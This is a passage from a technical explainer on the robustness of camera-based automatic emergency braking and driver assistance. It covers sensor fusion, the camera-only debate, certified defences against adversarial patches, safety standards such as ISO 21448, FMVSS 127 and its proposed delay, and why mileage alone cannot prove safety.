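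| Network | Clean image | Strongest vertical blur | Clean radar | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| CRN | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the change within each test is meaningful. Blur lowered both networks' scores by a quarter even though the radar data were intact, while losing most of the radar data made little difference. The other three networks estimate distance. In the worst of them, the same blur increased the average error about fivefold, while the missing radar points increased it by less than 3%.

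Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the networks use radar. Object-detection networks commonly find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match those objects. Radar then cannot reveal a pedestrian the camera has missed, which is also the weakness of requiring both sensors to agree.

The scores may understate the problem. Under six of the eight kinds of blur and distortion, they levelled off at almost the same values, about 0.27 and 0.35, perhaps because the networks were detecting almost nothing in the front view and the remaining score came from the car's other cameras. The study did not test this explanation.

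Fusion with lidar has a similar weakness. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that networks that merge camera and lidar data into one map get substantially worse when either input is missing or corrupted. Several designs from 2026 try to prevent this:

- *SB-BEVFusion* adds a module that handles a missing or corrupted input, and reports better results than earlier merged designs in a wide range of simulated failures.
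- *RAF* (2026) estimates how reliable the camera is at each pixel and suppresses the unreliable parts before merging. On K-Radar, a dataset that includes bad weather, this gave consistent overall gains over using lidar and radar without the camera.
- *SARFusion* (2026) keeps separate camera, lidar and fusion branches and selects the more reliable one for each object.
- *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) corrects the corrupted data just before merging, so engineers do not have to retrain the detector.

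These research results on recorded data show that engineers can reduce the weakness, but an assessor still needs to know whether the car on sale uses such a method. A simple test is to cover the camera on a closed track and see whether the car still brakes for a target that its radar can detect. If the car switches AEB off instead, the radar provides no backup.

Fusion protects against a deliberate attack only if the attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a single specially shaped, 3D-printed object could defeat camera and lidar detection together. A second sensor makes an attack harder, but a safety analysis can't assume that the two sensors will fail independently when someone is trying to make both fail.

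### The dispute over camera-only cars

For nearly two decades, developers of automated vehicles agreed that safe operation required several kinds of sensor, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. In 2016, Tesla instead adopted the view that cameras and computing power would eventually be enough. It later removed radar and ultrasonic sensors from its cars.

Motor24's *Elon Musk usa recuo da Volvo para revalidar aposta da Tesla* collects Tesla's reasons for relying on cameras. Musk argues that people drive with eyes and brains, and that roads were built for them. This is good evidence that vision can support driving at a human level, but not that today's cameras and networks match human vision. People also crash in fog and darkness, so a system that only matched human vision would still fail to prevent many of those crashes.

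Tesla's second reason is that sensor readings can conflict. In August 2025, Musk claimed that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025). The arithmetic above partly supports him, because adding a poor radar under the either-sensor rule increased false activations sixfold. But removing the radar only makes the car rely on the camera even when the camera is wrong, and it removes a way of detecting the error.

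The third reason is cost and complexity, and cost can also affect safety. Suppose a camera-only system prevents 50% of a certain kind of crash and comes on every car, while a better system prevents 60% but is affordable on only 70% of cars. Across all cars, the better system would then prevent 42% of those crashes, fewer than the camera-only system. Tesla also gains training data from a large fleet of similar cars.

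Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the driverless taxi company Waymo, argued in a 2026 talk that the safety of a system with limited sensors stops improving too early, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He showed a dust storm in which the camera image was almost useless but lidar clearly revealed a pedestrian. In another example, a branch stuck to a car and the wipers could not remove it, so the car used its other sensors to return to the depot.

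Dolgov said the sensors are "not backups to each other", because Waymo merges their data into one view. His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai had described lidar and radar to Fortune (2025) as "an additional safety net". The two descriptions are compatible, since merged data can improve ordinary driving and help when one sensor fails.

The camera supplier Mobileye has promoted a stricter separation, which it calls True Redundancy. One system drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, and the car combines their results. Suppose each makes a serious error in one hour in 10,000. If the errors are independent, both systems err in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 1% of one system's errors have a cause that also makes the other err, both err in the same hour about once in a million hours. Keeping the systems separate makes each easier to test, but it does not guarantee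 that their errors will be independent.

Sterling Anderson, who once led Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now General Motors' chief product officer, also criticised the removal of radar in an October 2026 interview. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* reports his argument that radar measures relative speed directly and works in conditions that impair cameras. GM plans to sell a system with all three sensors, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Waymo does in promoting its own design.

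The evidence from driverless taxis favours Waymo over Tesla, but it does not show whether Waymo's sensors are the reason, because the companies' software, maps and operating areas also differ. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million miles. Tesla's had covered only 380,000 miles without a safety monitor, too few to measure such rare crashes.

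In October 2026, Musk said that the main obstacle to longer night hours for Tesla's Austin taxis was avoiding pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Lidar would help when an animal is close in colour to the road, but it would not prevent every such accident. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* notes that a Waymo car reportedly ran over a cat. The latest version of Waymo's car has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars.

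For driver assistance, Dolgov concedes that a camera-only design is "a very reasonable way to go". The track tests described earlier are consistent with this, since cars with radar did not always brake better at night than camera-only ones. But Tesla's crashes in poor visibility also involved a driver assistance system. Radar is most justified where partial automation may run in fog or glare with an inattentive driver, provided the software can act on a hazard the camera has missed. Braking complaints rose after Tesla dropped radar, as discussed in a later section.

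### Recent changes of sensor

Volvo has dropped lidar from its EX90 and ES90 for reasons that had at least as much to do with supply and computing as with safety, though Musk has presented the decision as proof that he was right. Focus.ua's *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции* reports that the lidar produced more data than the EX90's original computer could process, so functions that needed it stayed off for months. Volvo later upgraded the computer but never delivered all the promised functions. Its lidar supplier, Luminar, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and Volvo has postponed any decision on lidar in future models until at least 2029.

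Other manufacturers are adding lidar. GM aims to introduce its system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. Leggett (2026) reports in *Innoviz to develop LiDAR-based perception stack for highway driving* that a large, unnamed carmaker has commissioned lidar-based software for highway driving from the supplier Innoviz. Rivian's R2 with lidar will not reach customers until 2027. Castillo (2026), a Rivian owner, argues in the editorial *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* that better cameras could let Rivian drop it. A sensor on the roof may contribute nothing to braking, as the EX90 shows, so an assessor has to check which functions use it.

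### Training on harder images

Engineers can add blur, noise or artificial fog to copies of the training images while keeping the correct answers unchanged. This doesn't make the network larger, so it runs as fast as before. How much this helps depends heavily on the test. Michaelis and colleagues' altered textures, described earlier, helped far more on synthetic corruptions than in real rain, snow and darkness.

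Adversarial training uses the worst change the software can find instead of a random one. It looks for network weights w that minimise

average over images x of the largest J(f(x + δ), y) for any allowed change δ

Here f is the network with weights w, y is the correct answer, and J is large when the network's output is far from y. If the software takes ten steps to find each δ, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. The car's computer does no extra work, but the network may become less accurate on ordinary images.

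*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applied this method to a network that predicts other road users' paths. The paper's measure of the attack's success fell only from 40% to 35%. On ordinary scenes, the average error in the predicted final position rose from 2.18 m to 2.22 m. This was one lidar-based attack, so the figures do not apply directly to cameras. More generally, training protects best against attacks the engineers already know, and a new type may still succeed.

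### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks by someone who knows exactly how it works. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one for image classifiers that protects against a patch, a small area of the image that the attacker can fill with any pattern.

The idea is to cover the patch without knowing where it is. If the image is n pixels wide, the largest expected patch is p pixels wide, and the software uses k mask positions in each direction, then

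step between masks = (n − p + 1) ÷ k, rounded up

mask width = p + step − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and six positions, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The 36 square masks overlap enough for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. The software then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 resulting images. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer.
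2. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 new answers match the minority answer, it outputs that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it outputs the majority answer.

The guarantee applies if the classifier gives the correct answer on the unaltered image under every pair of masks. At least one mask covers the patch, and the classifier answers correctly under that mask, so the first-round answers cannot all be wrong. If a minority answer is wrong, its mask has left some of the patch visible. One of the second masks then covers the patch and restores the correct answer, so the 36 answers do not all match and the software rejects the wrong one. If the majority answer is wrong, the correct answer is in the minority. When the first mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the correct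 answer under every second mask, so the software outputs that answer before reaching step 3.

On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes of everyday images, the best version classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. For 62.1% of the test images, no single square patch covering up to 2% of the image could cause an error. The remaining images have no such guarantee, though they are not necessarily vulnerable.

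The assumptions limit what this means for a car:

- The attacker uses one patch, no larger than the defender expects. For a stop sign 75 cm wide that fills the image, 2% is a sticker about 11 cm square. A poster over the whole sign is outside the guarantee.
- Several patches are harder to defend against. With two patches of 1% each, and masks designed for two, the guarantee covered 45.8% of a smaller sample of images, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%.
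- Certification needs the correct answer, so it gives a rate for a labelled test set. It cannot certify the image in front of a moving car.
- The proof covers classification only. It does not cover finding the object, measuring its distance or deciding to brake.

The defence took 672 milliseconds per image on the researchers' hardware, in which time a car at 80 km/h travels 15 m. With fewer masks it took 79 milliseconds, but the guarantee then covered only 44.3% of images. A camera taking 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. An attack can also increase the delay. If the results for six masks differ from the majority, the software may need 252 classifications instead of 36.

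*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label, and extends it to images with several. Faster methods also exist. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, note that strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended network. They reduce this by making each early feature in the network depend on only a small area of the image. The number of features a patch can corrupt in each direction is

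(patch width + width of the area each feature covers − 1) ÷ spacing between features, rounded up

A 32-pixel patch can affect 4 of the 14 features across a 224-pixel image if each feature covers an area 33 pixels wide and the areas are spaced 16 pixels apart. The software can then mask a few features instead of repeatedly processing the whole image. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network but lose some accuracy and certified protection.

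### Certified detection of hidden objects

For braking, the more relevant guarantee is that a patch cannot hide an object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines in turn. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps sides, which makes 120 extra images. After removing duplicates, it adds the objects found in these images to the detections from the full image.

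Tests of the defence used everyday photographs, with a patch covering 1% of the image. With one detector, the guarantee covered 58.9% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 46.7% when it was close and 18.0% when it could be on the object itself, as with patterned clothing. On unaltered images, the defence lowered average precision only from 94.3% to 92.9%.

The default guarantee is that the detector finds some part of the object and classifies it correctly, which may not be enough to brake in time. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 42 m away and the detector finds only the upper half of the body. The camera in the earlier examples is 1.2 m above the road, so software that treats the bottom of the box as the point of contact with the road would calculate a distance of 144 m.

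Accepting an object detected in any of 120 masked images is also a form of the either-sensor rule. It makes hiding an object harder, but gives an attacker more chances to make the system detect one that is not there, and the guarantee does not cover these false detections. The method also needed eight graphics processors and further optimisation to process 25 images a second.

### Checking motion against class

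A cheaper approach is to check the software's own output for contradictions. PercepGuard, described in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), checks whether an object's motion fits the class the detector assigned to it. A second network classifies the object, for example as a car or a pedestrian, using only the positions and shapes of the sequence of boxes around it. If the two classes differ, the software raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, an attacker who makes a car look like a pedestrian must also make its box move like a pedestrian's.

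PercepGuard originally detected 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%, according to *FlyTrap* (2025). *Fight Fire with Fire*, which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars had been misclassified as pedestrians. PercepGuard obtained an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

Later attacks avoided PercepGuard's check. In the 2024 trajectory study, the attack shifted boxes slightly without changing the class, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. Against *FlyTrap*, an attack on cameras that follow a chosen target, PercepGuard's detection rate averaged 2.8%, which is below its original false alarm rate. Neither attack relied on the misclassification that PercepGuard was designed to detect, so the results are stronger evidence that its protection is narrow than that it fails at its intended task.

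If the 5% false-alarm rate holds for every track, the software flags one track in 20 when nobody is attacking, so a car that braked at each alarm would be dangerous.

Other checks compare different views of the same scene:

- *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the detector's boxes with the output of a second network that outlines each object pixel by pixel. It needs no extra training.
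- *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to find contradictions between overlapping cameras and between successive images.
- *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) checks whether objects in lidar data move plausibly. Its prototype detected faked cars with a 98% success rate and ran 41 times a second, so such checks can be fast enough for driving.

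The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. If the software deletes a suspicious object, a false alarm can cause the car to ignore a real pedestrian. It is safer to keep the object's track, treat its class as unknown, and brake if it is on a collision course. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep objects' tracks.

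## Meeting the standards and approval tests

Extra sensors, cross-checks and better training reduce the risk from a corrupted image, but the manufacturer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineering standards describe how to show this for a whole system, while regulations and consumer ratings require specific tests. A car can pass all the required tests without being driven in fog or low sun.

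### How a safety argument is built

A safety argument, also called a safety case, links a claim about the car to evidence. The top claim might be that AEB creates no unreasonable risk within its operating conditions. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with a test, a calculation or an inspection.

One of the narrower claims might be that the car stops for a pedestrian in the dark at 50 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 19 m to stop. The claim therefore depends on three other claims: that the detector recognises the pedestrian at 19 m or more, that the brakes engage within half a second, and that the road provides enough grip. Track tests can support the first two, but the third is an assumption about where people will drive. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 26 m, so a test that showed recognition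 at 20 m no longer supports the claim.

An assessor should look for assumptions like this one and ask for the evidence against each claim, such as failed runs and the software version that produced them.

### Which standard covers which failure

| Cause of the failure | Example | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in hardware or software | The camera freezes and keeps sending the same image | ISO 26262 |
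| A working system that does not perform well enough | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the detector | ISO 21448 |
| Weaknesses in a machine-learning component | The training data contain few wheelchair users | ISO/PAS 8800, used with the two above |
| An attack | Someone installs altered software in the car | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine whether the hazard gets an automotive safety integrity level from A to D or needs only ordinary quality management. Level D requires the strictest development and testing. Sudden full braking on a busy motorway would rate highly because the driver behind has little chance to respond.

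This method works when engineers can define correct behaviour and detect departures from it. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in glare may be running exactly as its developers built it, with no fault to find. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this case, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning, including how to specify, collect and check training data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity before they can get a new model approved.

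### A pedestrian in low sun under ISO 21448

Suppose a partially automated car is driving through a town towards a low sun, and a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses ahead. ISO 21448 calls the circumstance that sets off the failure a triggering condition, which here is the low sun, perhaps combined with a dirty windscreen. The functional insufficiency is that the detector needs more contrast than the camera can provide in the glare. The hazard is that the car does not brake.

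The engineers next estimate the risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, which they should set before they see the results. In this invented example, a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, and the criterion is at most five collisions a year across the fleet from this cause:

collisions per year = hours driven × emergencies per hour × share in low sun × share missed × share the driver fails to avoid

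If a car needs to brake hard for a pedestrian once in 20,000 hours, 1% of these emergencies occur in low sun, the system misses 30% of those, and the driver fails to avoid half of the missed ones, the result is

300,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 22.5

The design fails the criterion, so the engineers change it. They might fit a camera with a wider brightness range or allow the radar to trigger braking by itself. The car could also calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, and slow down before the sun dazzles the camera. If these changes cut the share missed to 3%, the estimated number of collisions falls to about two a year.

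The engineers then have to verify the new miss rate. About 100 independent test runs without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%. Repeating one run 100 times with the same sun, coat and windscreen would not show this, because the runs would not be independent.

The other inputs matter just as much. If 3% of the emergencies occur in low sun instead of 1%, the estimate is about seven collisions a year and the car fails again. The driver, who is looking into the same sun, may fail more than half the time.

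These steps deal with a triggering condition the engineers already know. ISO 21448 also requires a search for unknown ones, through road driving, simulation and analysis of unexpected events. The search might find that sunlight reflected from a glass building has the same effect at noon, when software that checks only the sun's height would take no precautions. Before release, the manufacturer has to judge whether the residual risk, which the engineers cannot remove, is acceptable. It then has to monitor cars on the road for signs that its estimate was wrong.

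### Who is responsible for an altered sign

An attacker who puts stickers on a speed-limit sign does not break into the car's computers, so the safety and cybersecurity teams might each assume the other is handling the threat. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, which other standards address, while cybersecurity engineers may regard the sign as part of the road.

The cybersecurity rules can be read to cover attacks that alter what the camera sees. UN Regulation 155's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Like an altered sign, the magnet requires no intrusion into the car's systems. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer can include altered signs, road patches and projected images in the threat analysis that ISO/SAE 21434 requires. But neither document prescribes a test with an altered sign,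 so a manufacturer could rate the threat as unlikely and do little about it.

ISO 21448 still applies when an object misleads the camera by accident. For example, a sign damaged by weather or covered in ordinary graffiti is a foreseeable triggering condition. The practical solution is for the manufacturer to name one team responsible for misleading objects in the scene, whatever their cause. An assessor should ask which team that is and which altered objects it has tested.

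### What the US rule requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US rule on AEB for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Congress ordered such a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Its speeds, as NHTSA (2024) sets them out in its reply to manufacturers, come in two sets:

| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| AEB and the collision warning must operate | Above 10 and below 145 km/h | Above 10 and below 73 km/h |
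| Highest speed in the track tests | 100 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Result required in the track tests | No contact | No contact |

The track tests do not cover the upper part of each operating range. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs 62 m to stop from 100 km/h but 122 m from 145 km/h. A camera that recognises a stopped car at 70 m could therefore be good enough for the fastest test but recognise the car far too late at the top of the operating range. The rule does not specify when braking must begin, because NHTSA left the timing to manufacturers, provided their choice is not clearly erroneous.

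In the vehicle tests, the target ahead is stopped, moving slowly or braking. In the pedestrian tests, a dummy crosses the road, stands in the car's path or walks along it. In the daytime tests, a child dummy also runs out from behind parked vehicles. The night tests use low beams and high beams separately, so a car cannot pass on high beams alone.

Two tests check for false activation, one by driving the car over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and the other by driving it between two parked cars. NHTSA chose them as the most common situations that cause difficulty, and acknowledges that they are not comprehensive. The steel plate mainly tests radar, because it returns a strong echo. Neither test includes an overpass shadow or a picture of a person on the back of a van, either of which could mislead a camera.

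The system must also detect its own malfunctions, including degradation caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and show the driver a warning light. Mud or snow on the camera's window clearly counts. Fog and glare are less certain cases because they do not obstruct the sensor itself. If the system reduces its performance below the standard in response to them, it must show the light, but if it does not detect them, the driver may get no warning.

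In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA may then buy one and test it. In Europe, an approval authority has to approve the model before the manufacturer can sell it.

### The manufacturers' objections

The main dispute is whether any contact should count as a failure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research could avoid contact in every scenario, and even that vehicle did not do so in every run. At 65 km/h in the dark, no vehicle avoided the pedestrian dummy every time. NHTSA replied that the best vehicle cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it for the rule. That vehicle's remaining impacts were at about 5 km/h or less. The agency also pointed to IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided it in every run rose from 10% to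 56% between model years 2023 and 2024.

This was good evidence of rapid progress, but not good evidence that most manufacturers could comply by 2029. US law allows NHTSA to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, so it did not need to prove that every car could already pass.

Toyota and Volkswagen wanted the rule to permit contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians a year, along with 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and one more death. It put the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the rule's expected benefit from pedestrian AEB.

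The petitioners also wanted several attempts at each test, so that a car could pass by avoiding contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. They pointed out that the US brake standard, FMVSS 135, allows repeated stops. NHTSA answered that FMVSS 135 allows them to make up for differences in how well human test drivers press the pedal, whereas AEB brakes by itself and a robot presses the pedal when a test requires it.

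The choice greatly affects which cars pass. The table's figures are for independent runs, and the last column is for one run in each of 20 test conditions.

| Chance of avoiding contact per run | Passes one run | Passes five out of seven | Passes 20 conditions, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | Almost 100% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 98% |

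Under the five-out-of-seven rule, a car that hits the dummy one time in ten would nearly always pass. The single-run rule excludes such cars, but a car that succeeds 99% of the time still has almost a one-in-five chance of failing at least one test. To be reasonably sure of compliance, the manufacturer has to design for much better performance than a single run would suggest.

Track conditions make this harder. The Alliance showed road grip falling from about 0.98 to 0.92 as the surface warms from 2°C to 50°C, and said that stopping distance could vary by 2.5 to 3 m or more. The figure is plausible, since that change in grip adds 2.6 m to the braking distance from 100 km/h. NHTSA replied that its test conditions address many of these concerns, because they set a temperature range and exclude rain, snow, and any fog, smoke or other particles that affect visibility. These exclusions make the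 test fairer and more repeatable, but they also mean it doesn't cover several of the conditions in which cameras fail.

In the dispute described earlier over whether the rule would increase false braking, the Alliance also argued that recalls would be unfair if the rule itself had pushed manufacturers to make AEB more sensitive. NHTSA answered that the rule does not require false braking, which would be an engineering failure, and that good intentions do not excuse a manufacturer from a recall. It also expected the rule's benefits to be 17 to 21 times its costs, so they would still exceed the costs if there were some additional rear-end crashes.

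### Where the 2029 deadline stands

The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, or a year later for small-volume manufacturers. NHTSA has proposed a delay but had not adopted it as of early December 2026.

In November 2024 the agency made minor changes in response to the petitions but kept the main requirements. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm article by Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), the Alliance sued on 17 January 2025. The next month, the court paused the case at the government's request so that the new administration could review the rule. NHTSA (2025) moved the date on which the November amendments enter the regulations, called the effective date, to 20 March 2025. This did not change the date by which cars must comply.

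On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadlines to September 2031 and September 2032. The change is not yet final, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement says that it "extends" the mandate and Land Line reports the new dates as settled. The public will have 60 days to comment after the notice of proposed rulemaking appears in the Federal Register. Until NHTSA issues a final rule, a manufacturer planning a 2030 model still has to design for the existing date.

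The agency's stated reason is that it is unsure whether the fleet can comply in time. Land Line quotes its concern that manufacturers could be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell. In 2024, NHTSA argued that the trend in test results made 2029 practicable. Its administrator now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", citing the preliminary tests of 2025 models.

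The proposal also includes a procedure to verify that AEB detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. Manufacturers had asked for one in their petitions, and NHTSA refused in 2024. For camera-based systems, the procedure could matter more than the delay, because without it nobody knows how large an obstruction the system must detect, or how quickly. Its value will depend on whether it tests a partly covered lens or only a disconnected sensor.

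John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, welcomed the proposal but still wants substantial changes to the rule. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports his warning that manufacturers might otherwise stop selling some models. It also gives NHTSA's earlier estimate that the rule, once in force, would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. These figures apply to a fleet with compliant AEB, so a two-year delay would not translate directly into 720 more deaths in its first two years. The additional deaths would build up as cars sold without compliant AEB in 2029 to 2031 stayed on the road.

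The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group found the decision confusing at a time when the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, but many driverless cars carry far more sensors than an ordinary car with AEB.

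### UN regulations, EU law and Euro NCAP

UN Regulation 152 is the international counterpart of FMVSS 127. It requires AEB to work at 10 to 60 km/h for vehicles ahead and 20 to 60 km/h for pedestrians, and later versions add cyclists. The car must avoid a collision at lower speeds, but at higher speeds it need only reduce the impact speed. Drivers may switch the system off, but it must turn back on when they next start the car. FMVSS 127, by contrast, bars a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off.

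The UN performance requirements are set for good light with no direct, blinding sunlight. Under the regulation, AEB may perform less well in other conditions, but it may not simply switch itself off. This provision lets an assessor ask what the car does in low sun, even though the regulation sets no pass mark for it.

Two other UN regulations apply to steering. UN Regulation 79 limits the lateral acceleration that lane keeping may produce in a car to 3 m/s², and requires a warning if the driver's hands are off the wheel for more than 15 seconds. In the lane from the earlier example, a car wrongly steered from the middle at 3 m/s² reaches the line in 0.75 seconds, so the limit alone does not give the driver enough time to react. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, its term for partial automation. The system must monitor whether the driver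 is paying attention, and the manufacturer must define the system's limits and report safety-relevant events after sale.

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 171. After investigating two fatal crashes with Level 2 systems, the NTSB recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA write safety regulations for such systems. NHTSA had not yet responded when the law firm Covington (2026) reviewed the year's developments. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation body approved a global regulation on automated driving, but it covers cars that drive themselves, not those a driver must supervise.

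The EU's General Safety Regulation makes these systems compulsory in stages:

| System | New models | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| AEB for vehicles ahead | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency lane keeping | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| AEB for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2024 | July 2026 |

The EU AI Act can classify AI that serves as a safety component of a car as high-risk, but most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products covered by vehicle-approval law. A camera-based AEB system therefore does not need a separate AI Act assessment of its training data or accuracy. However, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

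Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, can set stricter requirements than the law because manufacturers want good ratings. Its 2026 protocols score cars in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. They give more weight to driver monitoring and vary the standard crash-avoidance scenarios to check that a car's performance does not depend on one exact set-up. The tests also include pedestrians at night. A high rating is useful evidence about the scenarios tested, but it averages many results, so an assessor needs the score for each scenario.

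### What the tests leave out

| Known failure condition | In the US and UN AEB tests | Where it may otherwise be covered |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Excluded | The manufacturer's ISO 21448 analysis |
| Darkness | The US rule tests pedestrians at night; the basic UN pedestrian test takes place in daylight | Euro NCAP night tests |
| Fog, rain or dust | The US tests exclude it; the UN tests assume good conditions | The manufacturer's ISO 21448 analysis |
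| Dirt on the camera | No braking test with a dirty camera | The US duty to detect obstruction |
| Reflective or unusual clothing | Standard dummies | Independent tests |
| Altered signs and projected images | None | The manufacturer's threat analysis |

Kidd and Spivey's tests with reflective strips showed that the clothing gap is real. The US tests are also done on cars in as-new condition. NHTSA says they are not durability tests, so they do not cover a scratched windscreen or a camera that has shifted in its mount.

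Regulators omit these conditions because a legal standard has to give the same result at different tracks and on different days, and natural fog varies. But artificial rain, measured glare from a lamp and standard stains on the glass would be repeatable enough at least to compare cars. Until regulators or rating programmes adopt such tests, the only evidence on these conditions is likely to be in the manufacturer's safety argument, which is usually confidential.

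### Why mileage alone cannot fill the gap

Manufacturers often point to the distance their cars have driven without a serious crash. For rare events, the distance needed is enormous. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is exp(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the cars must drive far enough without a fatal crash for that chance to fall to 5%:

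m = ln(20) ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

Showing with 95% confidence that a car stays within a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need 30 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash occurs, the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles.

Even then, a dangerous condition can go unnoticed in the total. Suppose 0.5% of the miles are driven in low sun, and fatal crashes in low sun are 20 times as frequent as the limit allows, or one per 5 million miles. Only 1.5 million of the 300 million miles are in low sun, so the expected number of fatal crashes in those miles is 0.3. The chance of seeing none is exp(−0.3), or 74%.

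A large fleet of customers' cars covers such distances much faster, but the manufacturer may update the software several times a year, and miles driven with an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Drivers also affect the result, since they may have prevented crashes that the system would have caused. Mileage is better suited to measuring frequent errors. About 3,000 hours of driving without a false activation would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, provided the roads and weather match those that customers will face.

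## Reading crash and complaint records after sale

Crashes and complaints after sale can reveal failures that no approval test covered. When a car hits something without braking, the camera may have missed it, the software may have recognised the hazard but followed a rule not to respond, or the driver may have switched the function off. With partial automation, an investigator also has to explain why the driver did not step in.

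| Explanation | Evidence for it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | The image shows the hazard, but the software has no track of it, a late one or the wrong class | Assuming this because the car did not brake |
| Design limit | A rule in the software prevents a response even to a correct track | Accepting a limit that the manufacturer mentions only after the crash |
| Disabled function | The recorded status is "off" | Reading "no braking requested" as "off" |
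| Inattentive driver | Gaze, steering or phone data show disengagement while the hazard was in view | Ending the inquiry there |

A crash can have more than one explanation, and the explanation often differs from one function to another. An investigator should therefore examine cruise control, AEB, steering and warnings separately.

### A crossing trailer in Williston, 2016

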